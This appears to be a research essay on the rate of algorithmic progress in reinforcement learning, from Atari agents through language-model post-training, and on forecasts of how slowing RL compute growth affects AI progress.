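The doubling times can depend heavily on the method used to fit the curve. When Dorner used the score of C51, an agent from 2017, as the target, four methods gave doubling times from 1.2 to 42.6 months, because the record had changed only once in three years. Progress was also uneven. Atari researchers made almost none for more than a year and a half around 2016, and then predicting distributions of rewards led to a series of further gains. The trends also cannot continue for long. If one of the robot trends did, an agent would learn to walk from a single sample within six and a half years.

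Dorner also compared the best Atari scores at 200 million frames with the best scores at any number of frames. Scores doubled every 23 months at 200 million frames and every 12 months without a limit, while the largest projects increased their frames per game 450-fold. Dorner attributes about half of the progress to more samples, and the rest to better algorithms and more compute per sample. Separating the sources of progress is a similar problem for o1 and o3, except that the number of samples is known for the Atari results.

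### Fewer samples but more compute

Reinforcement learning algorithms can need fewer samples but more compute, as Rainbow did when it was retuned for small amounts of data. The algorithm stayed essentially the same but updated its network much more often. Dorner reports that it needed less than a tenth as many samples to reach the same median score, and cites a 32-fold increase in compute per sample. If it needed exactly a tenth, total compute rose by a factor of $32/10 = 3.2$.

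For an Atari researcher this can be a good exchange, especially if the aim is to learn about robots or medical treatment, where experience is expensive. For a language model it depends on what a rollout costs. Suppose that a developer could use a tenth as many rollouts by making 32 times as many updates on each. By the usual rule of thumb, the FLOP per parameter for each original token change from $2 + 6 = 8$ to

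$$\frac{2 + 32 \times 6}{10} = 19.4,$$

or 2.4 times as much. If generation takes 70% of chip time, the total time stays almost exactly the same. The method would save close to the full factor of ten only where running the environment costs far more than running and updating the model.

BBF also saves far more samples than compute. In one of Schwarzer and colleagues' comparisons, it roughly matches DQN with 500 times less data, though their text puts DQN's play at 256 hours, which would make the factor about 130. At the higher figure, BBF used 500 times fewer samples than DQN but only 16 times fewer updates (800,000 against 12.5 million), and each update was on a larger network. That means sample efficiency doubled about every 11 months over the eight years between the two agents, while the number of updates halved about every 25 months. The number of updates might have fallen faster for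 an agent built to save compute.

Some methods save both play and compute. BBF scored about twice as high as SR-SPR with the same amount of play and slightly less compute (5 A100-hours per game instead of 6). EfficientZero scored similarly to BBF but used four GPUs for 8.5 hours and about 512 processor cores.

By contrast, the five networks that Feigenbaum and colleagues trained together took 8.1 times as many GPU-hours as one. Each network has to evaluate the experience of all five, which takes $5^2 = 25$ evaluations for each one that a single network makes. Raising BBF's updates per step from two to eight takes only about four times the compute and brought its IQM above 1 in Schwarzer and colleagues' experiments, so it looks like the less compute-intensive way to use a small amount of data.

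### Go and Dota 2

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) measured progress in FLOP instead of samples, which is closer to what matters for language models. Most of its data concern image recognition and translation, but two cases come from RL.

In Go, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached the level of its predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, with about 8 times less compute, roughly a year later. Hernandez and Brown estimated that AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less compute than AlphaGo Zero's. AlphaZero matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so the reduction in compute needed to reach that level was $4.4 \times 700/390 \approx 7.9$ times.

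OpenAI retrained OpenAI Five, its agent for the team game Dota 2, from scratch and reached the same skill with a fifth of the compute, two months after the original had played its match against the human team OG. Much of the saving came from starting with the final network design and game rules. During the original ten-month run, the game's makers had changed the rules about every two weeks and OpenAI had repeatedly altered the network. Nobody would expect efficiency to keep improving at this rate, which would compound to about 15,000-fold a year ($5^6$).

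Hernandez and Brown warn that both cases cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of one research group, unlike their trend in image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months over seven years. Still, the Go result shows that an eightfold gain in a year is possible in RL, even when measured in compute. Go is also a closer comparison to language models than Atari is, because AlphaZero generates its own experience by running its network many times for every move.

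### Chance, tuning and details of the code

Some of the apparent progress in deep RL came from comparisons that other researchers couldn't reproduce or whose results had another explanation. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running task, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed so much that they could have passed for the curves of different algorithms.

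Implementation details can matter more than a paper's main idea. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of PPO's advantage over its predecessor TRPO to choices such as how the program scales rewards and sets the network's initial weights, rather than to clipping, which researchers had generally credited. PPO did better with these details alone than with clipping alone.

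Retuning an old method can also improve sample efficiency as much as inventing a new one. In Ye and colleagues' table, the retuned Rainbow has a higher median than SimPLe, which learns a video model of each game. SimPLe has the higher mean (0.44 against 0.26), so which method ranks higher depends on the average used. Dorner notes that two of the clearest advances in learning from little data in 2019 were versions of Rainbow with new settings, and sees them as a sign of new interest in small samples more than of new ideas.

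Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, reran several Atari 100K agents up to 100 times per game. They found that the usual practice of comparing point estimates from a few runs could lead to quite different conclusions from a fuller analysis. Many researchers have since adopted their remedies, including the interquartile mean (IQM) and confidence intervals. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses both, with five runs per game for its main results and three for tests with parts of its method removed.

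Language-model researchers rarely have the compute to repeat each experiment many times. Schwarzer and colleagues tested each change to BBF with 15 runs on each of 26 games. At eight updates per step, this takes about 2,000 A100-hours, about an eighth of the GPU-hours of a single leave-one-out run of ScaleRL. If weak baselines and lucky runs produced false gains in a field where repeating experiments takes so little compute, false gains are probably at least as common in RL for language models.

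### How well the comparison fits language models

Atari researchers kept finding large improvements for at least eight years after DQN. Large-scale RL for language models is only a few years old, so researchers are unlikely to have found all the large improvements yet. The two fields also share methods. PPO was designed for robots and games before developers applied it to language models, and ranked replay comes from the same research as Rainbow.

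However, methods that worked well on Atari have not always brought similar gains in language models. Ranked replay did not clearly improve average accuracy with GRPO. GRPO also has no value network, which is central to every agent from DQN to BBF. Almost all the record-setting methods in Dorner's study were off-policy and could use a sample for several updates, whereas language-model developers still rely mainly on fresh rollouts.

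Pre-training probably also leaves less to gain from better algorithms. An Atari agent starts with random weights and has to learn what a ball or an enemy looks like while it learns to play. EfficientZero's largest improvement came from predicting the next state of the game, and BBF also did much worse without a similar objective. A language model has already learned from trillions of predictions before RL begins. Larger networks also caused a problem in Atari that language models don't seem to share. When Feigenbaum and colleagues simply made BBF's network about five times as large, its IQM fell from 0.84 to 0.72 and training took 14 times as many GPU-hours. Larger Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, learned more efficiently from RL.

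Researchers designed Atari 100K to make data scarce, and some of the best methods on it help mainly when data is scarce. Ye and colleagues found that with plenty of data, EfficientZero didn't need its correction for old experience, and that predicting rewards over several steps together helped mostly early in training. SR-SPR's lead over SPR disappeared when Schwarzer and colleagues extended training from 100,000 steps to a million. BBF kept its lead and matched the performance Rainbow reaches after 20 million steps.

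For mathematics problems, where an attempt uses almost nothing except compute, BBF's slower progress in updates may be a better guide than Dorner's Atari rates. Halving the number of updates every 25 months is a gain of only 1.4 times a year. The faster rates could apply to tasks where each attempt needs something scarcer than chips, such as a robot or a laboratory. Developers working on those tasks would have the same reason as Atari researchers to use extra compute on every sample, though their agents would still start with far more knowledge than DQN did.

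## Measured rates of algorithmic progress in language models

*The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, says developers disclose too little about their post-training compute for anyone to reliably estimate how fast RL methods improve each year. Anyone who needs a rate therefore has to use one measured for something else. A rate is available for game-playing agents, but people usually use one for language models as a whole, which mostly reflects pre-training.

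### Rates estimated from past models

A commonly used estimate is that algorithmic progress makes language models about three times more compute-efficient each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues derived it in 2024 by fitting a formula to hundreds of past language models. Gundlach and colleagues summarise the result as the compute needed for a given performance halving every eight months and falling about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The formula assumes that all developers' methods are equally good at any given time. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho now calls this assumption clearly false and cites a critic who argues that true growth could be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

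In December 2025 Ho and colleagues published a higher figure of about sixfold a year, based on their combined benchmark scale, where capability is $k \ln C + b$. They averaged their estimates of $k$ from the three Llama generations to get 0.168. Subtracting $k \ln C$ from each leading model's capability gave its $b$, which rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore

$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 5.9.$$

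Much of the uncertainty comes from $k$. The first two Llama generations give yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues can't explain the difference. The full range is 1 to 50.

Frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, and on the central estimate slightly more than half of that came from better methods. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year would produce the other 0.25 units, and that rate is close to the measured growth of training runs.

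Progress may have sped up during the period covered by the sixfold average. When Ho and colleagues fitted a trend in frontier capability that could change slope, the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024. If compute contributed 0.25 units a year throughout, the yearly gain from methods rose from about 1.8-fold to 14-fold. Every model that raised the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so RL may be the cause. But the acceleration began months before o1, and the same test also detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contain none.

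The main published rate for post-training comes from a footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Anthropic estimates that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, the product of annual factors of 4.2 for raw compute, 2.8 for training algorithms and 3 for post-training. It calls the post-training figure an "informal estimate" and gives no derivation. The period also ends before o1, so the figure can't describe the recent growth of RL. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still multiplies it by similar rates for compute and pre-training to get growth of more than 30-fold a year, and lists prompting, tool use and ways of selecting answers among the improvements the figure covers. Multiplying the threefold rate by Ho and colleagues' sixfold rate would count some progress twice, because the benchmark scores behind the sixfold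 rate already include the effects of post-training.

Several other estimates fall near the lower end of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei and an estimate of threefold based on the falling price of using open models. The highest rates are for catch-up, which is the decline in the compute needed to match an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds a median of 16-fold a year across capability levels and a weighted average of about 60-fold. Its author expects 20-fold over the next year.

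Catch-up rates can be very sensitive to individual models. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with about a fifth of the compute. A line through those two points would imply a gain of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million times, a year. Distillation also raises catch-up rates without extending the frontier.

In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's own best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, across pre-training and post-training together, is tenfold a year. The last column of the table is based on the assumptions that raw compute grows fourfold a year and that each rate applies in full to RL.

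| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range | Months to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (2024) | 3 times | 1.5–64 | 11 |
| Benchmark scores, mostly pre-training (2025) | 6 times | 1–50 | 9 |
| Post-training, informal (2025) | 3 times | Not given | 11 |
| All training, best guess (2026) | 10 times | 2–50 | 7–8 |
| Catch-up with existing capabilities, best guess | 20 times | 2–200 | 6 |

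None of the ranges in the table reaches the 250-fold yearly gain that would keep up the pace set by o1 and o3.

### The step from GPT-4o to o1

Epoch AI has also converted one gain that came largely from RL, the step from GPT-4o to o1, into an equivalent amount of pre-training compute:

1. Fit an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models, plotted against their pre-training compute.
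2. Find the compute at which this curve reaches o1's score.
3. Divide by GPT-4o's training compute.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the estimate was about 9. Epoch AI's central estimate across the benchmarks and models it examined was about 10, with a range from 1 to 100.

Part of this gain comes from letting the model think for longer when it answers. To separate this effect from that of reasoning training, Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking, and assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Under that assumption, training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the same held for o1, training alone would account for a factor of about $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$. That may still be too high, because even with extended thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many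 tokens as its predecessor.

The tenfold gain from the switch to reasoning models has no natural yearly rate. OpenAI introduced o1 about four months after GPT-4o, and a tenfold gain every four months would be a thousandfold gain a year. Spread over the 18 months between GPT-4 and o1, the same gain is 4.6-fold a year. Neither rate can be used to predict when another gain of this size will come. The tenfold figure measures how much pre-training the switch could replace, so it would be the same whether OpenAI's RL algorithm was efficient or wasteful, as long as RL was a small part of total compute.

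### Gains that depend on growing compute

Gundlach and colleagues question whether a steady flow of new ideas produced the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training. They extrapolated their small experiments to 2023 compute levels and could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling, contributed a factor of 3.7, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6.

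The first two changes account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, and their value depends on the amount of compute. At $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain may be only about 20-fold, or roughly 1.3-fold a year.

Slower compute growth would then slow algorithmic progress too. If compute doubled each year instead of roughly quadrupling, the apparent gain in Gundlach and colleagues' fixed-design example would fall from 63% a year to 28%.

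This effect could be larger for RL than for pre-training, because RL's compute growth can slow by more. Suppose that a new RL method's advantage over GRPO doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. While RL compute grows a thousandfold a year, the advantage grows eightfold a year. Once compute grows only fourfold a year, the advantage grows just 1.5-fold. Extrapolating from the fast period would greatly overestimate the method's progress in the slow one. Gundlach and colleagues didn't study RL, but they mention it as a possible source of further scale-dependent gains.

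Their total of 3,360 is very uncertain. Changing the difference in slope between LSTMs and Transformers by 25% in either direction, while keeping the result measured at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, gives totals from 485 to about 36,000. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho also objects that an earlier version of the paper extrapolated over five orders of magnitude.

Ho thinks better data explains much of the measured progress. A tenfold efficiency gain each year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, but the two designs don't look different enough to explain that. Capabilities also kept rising in the year before February 2026, although training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. In RL, the counterpart to better data is better tasks and environments. Progress there may depend less on compute growth than on how fast developers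 can build and check new tasks.

### The compute that research takes

Finding better algorithms takes a great deal of compute. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of the $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese developers, they used stock-market filings to estimate shares of 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million and 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million. A single video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's training compute, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if that model's family is excluded. Spending outside final training runs went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models, and other research.

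As RL takes up more of the training run, testing an RL method at full scale uses a larger share of a developer's research compute. If the final run takes a tenth of that compute, the remaining nine tenths is enough for 900 full-scale RL tests when RL makes up 1% of the run, but only 18 when RL makes up half. If research compute then grows at the same rate as the training run, the number of tests stays at 18.

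Small tests are an imperfect substitute for full-scale runs, as the ScaleRL experiments showed. The Epoch AI essay quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." RL developers now face the same difficulty as pre-training researchers, because full-scale RL runs are no longer cheap enough to use as tests.

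### AI systems that search for better algorithms

AI systems might speed up this research by writing code, running experiments and proposing new methods. In February 2026, the median estimate among Anthropic researchers was that Claude Opus 4.6 doubled their productivity. For the later Claude Mythos, the average estimate was a fourfold increase. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubts the true effect is that large, because the survey was informal and an earlier study found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates that the true gain in labour productivity is about 1.6-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that people also use AI for low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped.

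Research speeds up by less than labour productivity does, because experiments still need compute. If research output depended equally on labour and compute, a 1.6-fold gain in labour productivity would speed up research by a factor of $\sqrt{1.6}$, or about 26%. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency would then become about fourfold. Even the claimed fourfold gain in productivity would only double the pace of research, turning the threefold yearly gain into ninefold.

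Records of finished work avoid some of the problems with surveys. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. They produced substantial pieces of software much more often, but this doesn't show that researchers found better training algorithms any sooner.

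Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, tested automated search on RL update rules. Their system used Gemini 3 Pro to propose a change to GRPO, write the code, train a model with it and record lessons for the next attempt. The best of 63 variants scored 52.5 on a weighted average of six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 47.8 for GRPO. That variant changes how the update scales the signal from rare successes.

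Much of that lead could be luck. With the new rule, the model solved 13 of the 30 problems in AIME 2025 at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 8 with GRPO, and the five additional problems account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points. The search also used the weighted average to choose between variants. If 63 useless variants differed from GRPO by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of them would lead by about 4.7 points on average. The model was a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, from a family that can improve in mathematics even with random rewards. The experiment shows that an AI system can run the whole search, but it doesn't establish that the new rule is better.

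AI agents have done well at developing whole training recipes when the target is narrow. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained a small Gemma model to score 89% on a test of calling software functions, while Google's tuned version scored 67%. But Google had to make its model good at many things, and the agents did not match that broad post-training. *Athanor* (2026) moves closer to broad post-training by having an agent direct long series of experiments on a base model, while separate software runs and measures each one.

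Such systems can try far more ideas than a human team, but every idea still needs at least one training run. They would help most if they got better at predicting from small runs which methods will work in large ones, because that would save compute, the scarcest input.

### Which rates could apply to RL

Some pre-training progress carries over directly to RL. RL trains the same network, so a more efficient design, such as a mixture of experts, also reduces the compute needed for rollouts and updates. Balancing model size against training text has no direct equivalent in RL, although developers do have to balance rollouts against updates. Most of the measured pre-training gain came from switching to Transformers, which current RL already uses.

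Anthropic's threefold rate is less relevant than you would expect from its label, because a better prompt or a new tool can make a finished model more capable without making RL training more efficient. Better RL tasks probably do belong in a rate for RL, but their contribution is hard to separate from that of the algorithm.

RL for language models is new, which is a reason to expect a rate above threefold for a few years but doesn't support any particular number.

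Measuring the rate properly would require groups of models that differ only in RL compute, as the Llama models differ in pre-training compute. Comparing the models in each group would show how much performance improves with extra compute when the method is fixed.

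## What forecasters expect from better reinforcement learning algorithms

Nobody has reliably measured how fast RL algorithms for language models improve, so forecasts of their progress rely largely on judgement. None of the forecasters covered here gives a yearly multiplier for RL alone. Some estimate algorithmic progress as a whole, and others predict only that progress will slow, or that better RL won't make it faster than its existing trend.

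### Forecasts of a slowdown

In a May 2025 article for Epoch AI, Josh You calculated that the growth of RL compute would soon have to slow, and he thought progress in reasoning models might slow too. But he thought it very likely that o3 was still below the ceiling, because people who knew what was coming next were confident. He cited OpenAI researchers and a January 2025 essay by Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions. If compute rises in proportion to spending, the thousandfold increase from $1 million to $1 billion takes a year at the pace set by o1 and o3, but five years at fourfold annual growth.

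Epoch AI warned in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) that limits on RL compute could soon slow the exceptional gains of 2024 and 2025. Two months later, in its reply to Toby Ord, it said that RL had probably become considerably more efficient since o3, but gave no figure.

The reply also estimates that the cost of reaching a given capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. This decline weakens Ord's concern that RL improves performance mostly by making answers longer and more expensive. But it is weak evidence about RL algorithms, because distillation and better pre-training also reduce the cost.

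Ord was more specific about timing when he answered readers' questions in February 2026 (Tremlett and Ord, 2026, *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*). He thought RL compute could grow about tenfold before it matched pre-training compute, and then tenfold again, since OpenAI had already used ten times as much compute for GPT-4.5. He expected a little slowing in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+", so fast progress in 2026 would be little evidence against his forecast.

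Ord expects the boost that AI progress gets from growing compute to halve. When a reader asked whether it would then halve again with each generation of models, he answered that he meant only that scaling would be a substantially smaller deal, "maybe half as big". He thinks research and engineering can still improve RL, and he expects AI researchers to become more important as compute becomes less so. His forecast is about compute, so he could be right even if RL algorithms improve quickly.

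Readers of Ord's earlier essay on RL scaling disputed how poor the returns are. Ord estimates that a gain requiring 100 times as much pre-training compute would require $100^3$, or a million, times as much RL compute. One reader guessed that the exponent would be between 1.5 and 2, which reduces the million to between 1,000 and 10,000. The reader reasoned that developers had found it cheaper to add compute than good tasks, but that they would spend more on tasks once compute became expensive, and models would then overfit less. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, while an increase in the reader's range takes five to seven.

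Another reader expected the next thousandfold increase in RL compute to bring at least as much benefit as the last one. Progress could still slow, because the next thousandfold increase will take much longer.

### Whether the trend already includes better RL

In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guessed that all algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 4.5 each year. He started from Epoch AI's threefold rate for pre-training and raised it because reinforcement learning and better data can improve a model's work without lowering its pre-training loss. He said he didn't have a great method and mostly eyeballed the gains. He expected raw compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year, with spending rising 2.6-fold and chips giving 1.35 times as much compute per dollar. Combined, these rates give about 16-fold yearly growth in effective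 compute.

Greenblatt also guessed that OpenAI's RL run for o3 used about as much GPU time as pre-training GPT-4. That would leave room for about 30 times more RL compute, which growth at the pace set by o1 and o3 would use up in six months. He expected well-optimised RL to keep giving steady returns over at least another two or three tenfold increases in compute, so on these guesses the spare compute would run out before returns fell. He thought progress might slow at that point, but that far more algorithmic progress would still be possible.

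Within weeks of GPT-5's release in August 2025, Greenblatt argued that better RL tasks would help keep progress on trend but would not raise it above the trend. This was a reply to a more optimistic argument that developers had so far scaled up RL on poor tasks, and that capabilities would jump once they had good ones. According to Greenblatt, better tasks had already driven a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. A steady trend needs a constant supply of advances, and each one can feel like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

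He considered several ways in which he could be wrong:

- Developers might have started to invest seriously in tasks only recently. He thought that the effort would then come out of other work that was nearly as useful.
- AI systems might become able to build good training tasks by themselves. He expected this to happen gradually, with people and AI systems building tasks together first.
- Developers might have been making mistakes in their largest runs. He thought that they probably always would, because they keep moving to larger scales and new equipment.

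Greenblatt didn't rule out a breakthrough in any of these areas, but he saw no public evidence that one was likely.

His argument is harder to apply once RL compute stops growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a clear acceleration on several measures, which seems to coincide with the release of reasoning models in 2024. If the rapid growth of RL compute caused part of that acceleration, that part can't continue. Algorithms and tasks would then have to improve faster than before to keep progress on the steeper trend.

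### Effective compute in the AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to predict when AI systems will take over AI research. Like the earlier models described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the group's model measures progress in effective compute, which it estimates from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The model has no separate term for RL.

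One of the model's authors estimated that GPT-5 had 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. GPT-5 came out 29 months after GPT-4, so the estimate implies growth of about 45-fold a year. If raw compute had grown fourfold a year, software would have contributed about 11-fold a year.

A critic objected that the group may have mistaken a temporary acceleration for a lasting one, because developers were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base. The author replied that the model's uncertainty about the current trend covers this possibility. His own median estimate was that task length doubles every 5.5 months, slower than the most recent data suggested. He said he gives more weight to extrapolated trends than to arguments about particular methods. A slowdown in RL compute therefore affects this forecast only by making his reading of the trend somewhat more cautious.

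The same author disagreed with Ord about how much of the recent progress came from letting models think for longer. He pointed out that GPT-4o stops improving at tasks of around ten minutes however many tokens it uses, while GPT-5 can handle tasks of over two hours. For the longer tasks, no practical amount of extra thinking can replace GPT-5's better training.

### Time horizons when compute growth slows

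Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, give the most explicit model of how algorithmic progress depends on compute. They forecast the time horizon, a measure devised by the evaluation organisation METR. It is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Their model starts from two equations:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}.$$

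Here $Y$ is the time horizon, $C$ is training compute, $A$ is the multiplier from better algorithms, and $E$ is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger $\beta$ means new ideas become harder to find at a faster rate, and a larger $\lambda$ means experiments are more productive. In the long run, $\log A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $\log E$.

Suppose that training and experiments take fixed shares of total research compute $K$. Then

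$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = \gamma\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)\frac{d\log K}{dt},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues argue that $\gamma$ must be constant, because the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. If compute growth halves, growth in the time horizon then halves as well. Algorithms can't make up the difference, because in this model they improve only through experiments, which need compute.

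The model therefore excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems speed up research without extra compute. Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Language models would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029. At an 80% success rate, they would reach it seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

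The model also implies a rate of algorithmic progress, which is whatever growth in the time horizon compute can't explain:

$$\frac{d\log A}{dt} = \frac{1}{\gamma}\frac{d\log Y}{dt} - \frac{d\log C}{dt}.$$

If a time horizon doubles every seven months, its natural logarithm grows by 1.19 a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.454, and fourfold compute growth adds 1.39 a year to the logarithm of compute. This gives $1.19/0.454 - 1.39 = 1.23$, or about 3.4-fold a year. Using compute estimates for the models METR tested, they calculate 1.265, or about 3.5-fold, with a 95% interval of about 2-fold to 37-fold.

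That rate depends heavily on $\gamma$. In the same calculation, a $\gamma$ of 0.35 would give 7.5-fold progress a year, and 0.55 would give 2.2-fold. To estimate $\gamma$, Whitfill and colleagues needed models with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, and they used only two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. They inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores. They tested the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does.

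A single slope fitted both families fairly well over four orders of magnitude, but the largest models fell somewhat below the line. If that flattening is real, slower compute growth would delay a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two.

The 3.5-fold rate covers all algorithmic progress, from network design to RL. It may also be a poor guide to RL because neither family consists of reasoning models, so $\gamma$ mostly describes the returns to pre-training. Whitfill and colleagues also studied a slowdown in the growth of total compute, whereas growth in RL compute has to slow even if total compute keeps growing fourfold a year.

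Under the model, algorithmic progress would probably slow too if both slowdowns happen. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With that value, algorithms improve about 3.7-fold annually when compute grows fourfold annually, and about 1.9-fold when compute doubles annually.

### How much compute RL should get

Commenters on these forecasts have asked what ratio of pre-training to RL would make the best use of a given amount of compute. One calculated that splitting GPU time equally gives pre-training about four times as many FLOP as RL, and said this would be the best ratio only by an unlikely coincidence. The commenter thought the best ratio might be anywhere from 1:10 to 40:1 and knew of no research on the question. Researchers have since begun to study it with small chess-playing models.

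Tremlett and Ord include a simple rule from Ord, which is to divide compute in proportion to how much each use improves capabilities per doubling. To see why this works, suppose that capability is

$$a\log P + b\log R,$$

where $P$ is pre-training compute, $R$ is RL compute, and their sum is fixed. Capability is highest when $R/P = b/a$. Ord suggests that the ratio between pre-training, RL and inference might be 3:1:2, in which case RL gets a quarter of training compute. He offers these numbers only as an example. If RL compute is now a tenth of pre-training compute, as his estimate of the remaining room suggests, a ratio of 3:1 leaves room for about 3.3-fold growth instead of tenfold.

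In this formula, an algorithm that makes RL three times as efficient adds $b\log 3$ to capability however the developer divides the compute, so the best ratio stays at 3:1, with 25% of training compute going to RL. An algorithm that doubles $b$ changes the ratio to 3:2 and raises RL's share to 40%. A developer should therefore move compute to RL when a new algorithm makes the scaling curve steeper (raises $b$), but not when it only makes RL more efficient.

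The formula assumes that pre-training and RL improve the same skills. Another commenter argued that a developer might give RL 70% of its compute even if 5% were best for the skills both stages can improve, because some skills can be learned only through RL. High-quality text is also running out, which makes extra pre-training less useful. But Greenblatt noted in a later comment on his essay that pre-training seemed to be yielding substantial returns again, although he couldn't tell whether this came from more compute or better methods.

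### Assumptions that change the rate

The forecasters also count different things as algorithmic progress. Greenblatt leaves out hand-built training tasks because a developer can keep buying them and because they don't multiply compute as a better algorithm does. Epoch AI attributes a large part of RL's recent algorithmic progress to better and more varied tasks. Suppose that in a year a new update rule makes RL 1.5 times as efficient and hand-built tasks double the share of useful rollouts. If the two gains multiply, someone who counts the tasks will report a threefold gain, while Greenblatt will report a 1.5-fold gain.

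The tasks also cost money. Greenblatt estimated that training on one hard software task takes $10 to $1,000 of compute, and he thought it reasonable to spend a similar amount on building the task. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that hand-coding every possible task would be extremely expensive and slow, and that this is a reason to expect advanced AI somewhat later.

Forecasting models that use total training compute can also count growth in RL compute as better software. When RL made up 1% of a training run's compute, increasing it tenfold added only 9% to the total. If this improved the result as much as doubling the total would have, such a model records a software gain of $2/1.09 = 1.8$, even if the RL algorithm stayed the same. Part of the fast progress in 2024 and 2025 may have come from this growth in RL's share of compute. That part will disappear as the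 share stops rising, so forecasts that extrapolate it will be too high.

### Three scenarios

None of these forecasters gives a rate for RL alone, so the scenarios below use three possible rates. They assume that raw RL compute grows fourfold a year and that efficiency gains multiply it in full. The last column shows how long effective compute would take to grow 10,000-fold, the increase Ord estimated for a large gain from RL.

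| Scenario | RL algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective RL compute per year | Months to a tenfold increase | Years to a 10,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5 times | 6 times | 15 | 5.1 |
| Middle | 3 times | 12 times | 11 | 3.7 |
| High | 10 times | 40 times | 7.5 | 2.5 |

Compute growth alone would take 6.6 years to reach a 10,000-fold increase. If raw compute had kept growing a thousandfold a year, as it did with o1 and o3, it would have taken 16 months. Even the high scenario is only about half as fast as the o1 and o3 pace.

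In the low scenario, developers have already removed most of the obvious waste, and new methods bring small gains that often overlap. The small effects in the ScaleRL leave-one-out tests fit this scenario. So does the work of Gundlach and colleagues, who traced most of the measured progress in pre-training to changes whose value grew with compute. Atari agents improved at a similar rate, with the number of updates they needed falling by a factor of about 1.4 a year. The best new evidence for this scenario would be a large model that performed almost as well after its developer retrained it on the same tasks with a two-year-old RL algorithm.

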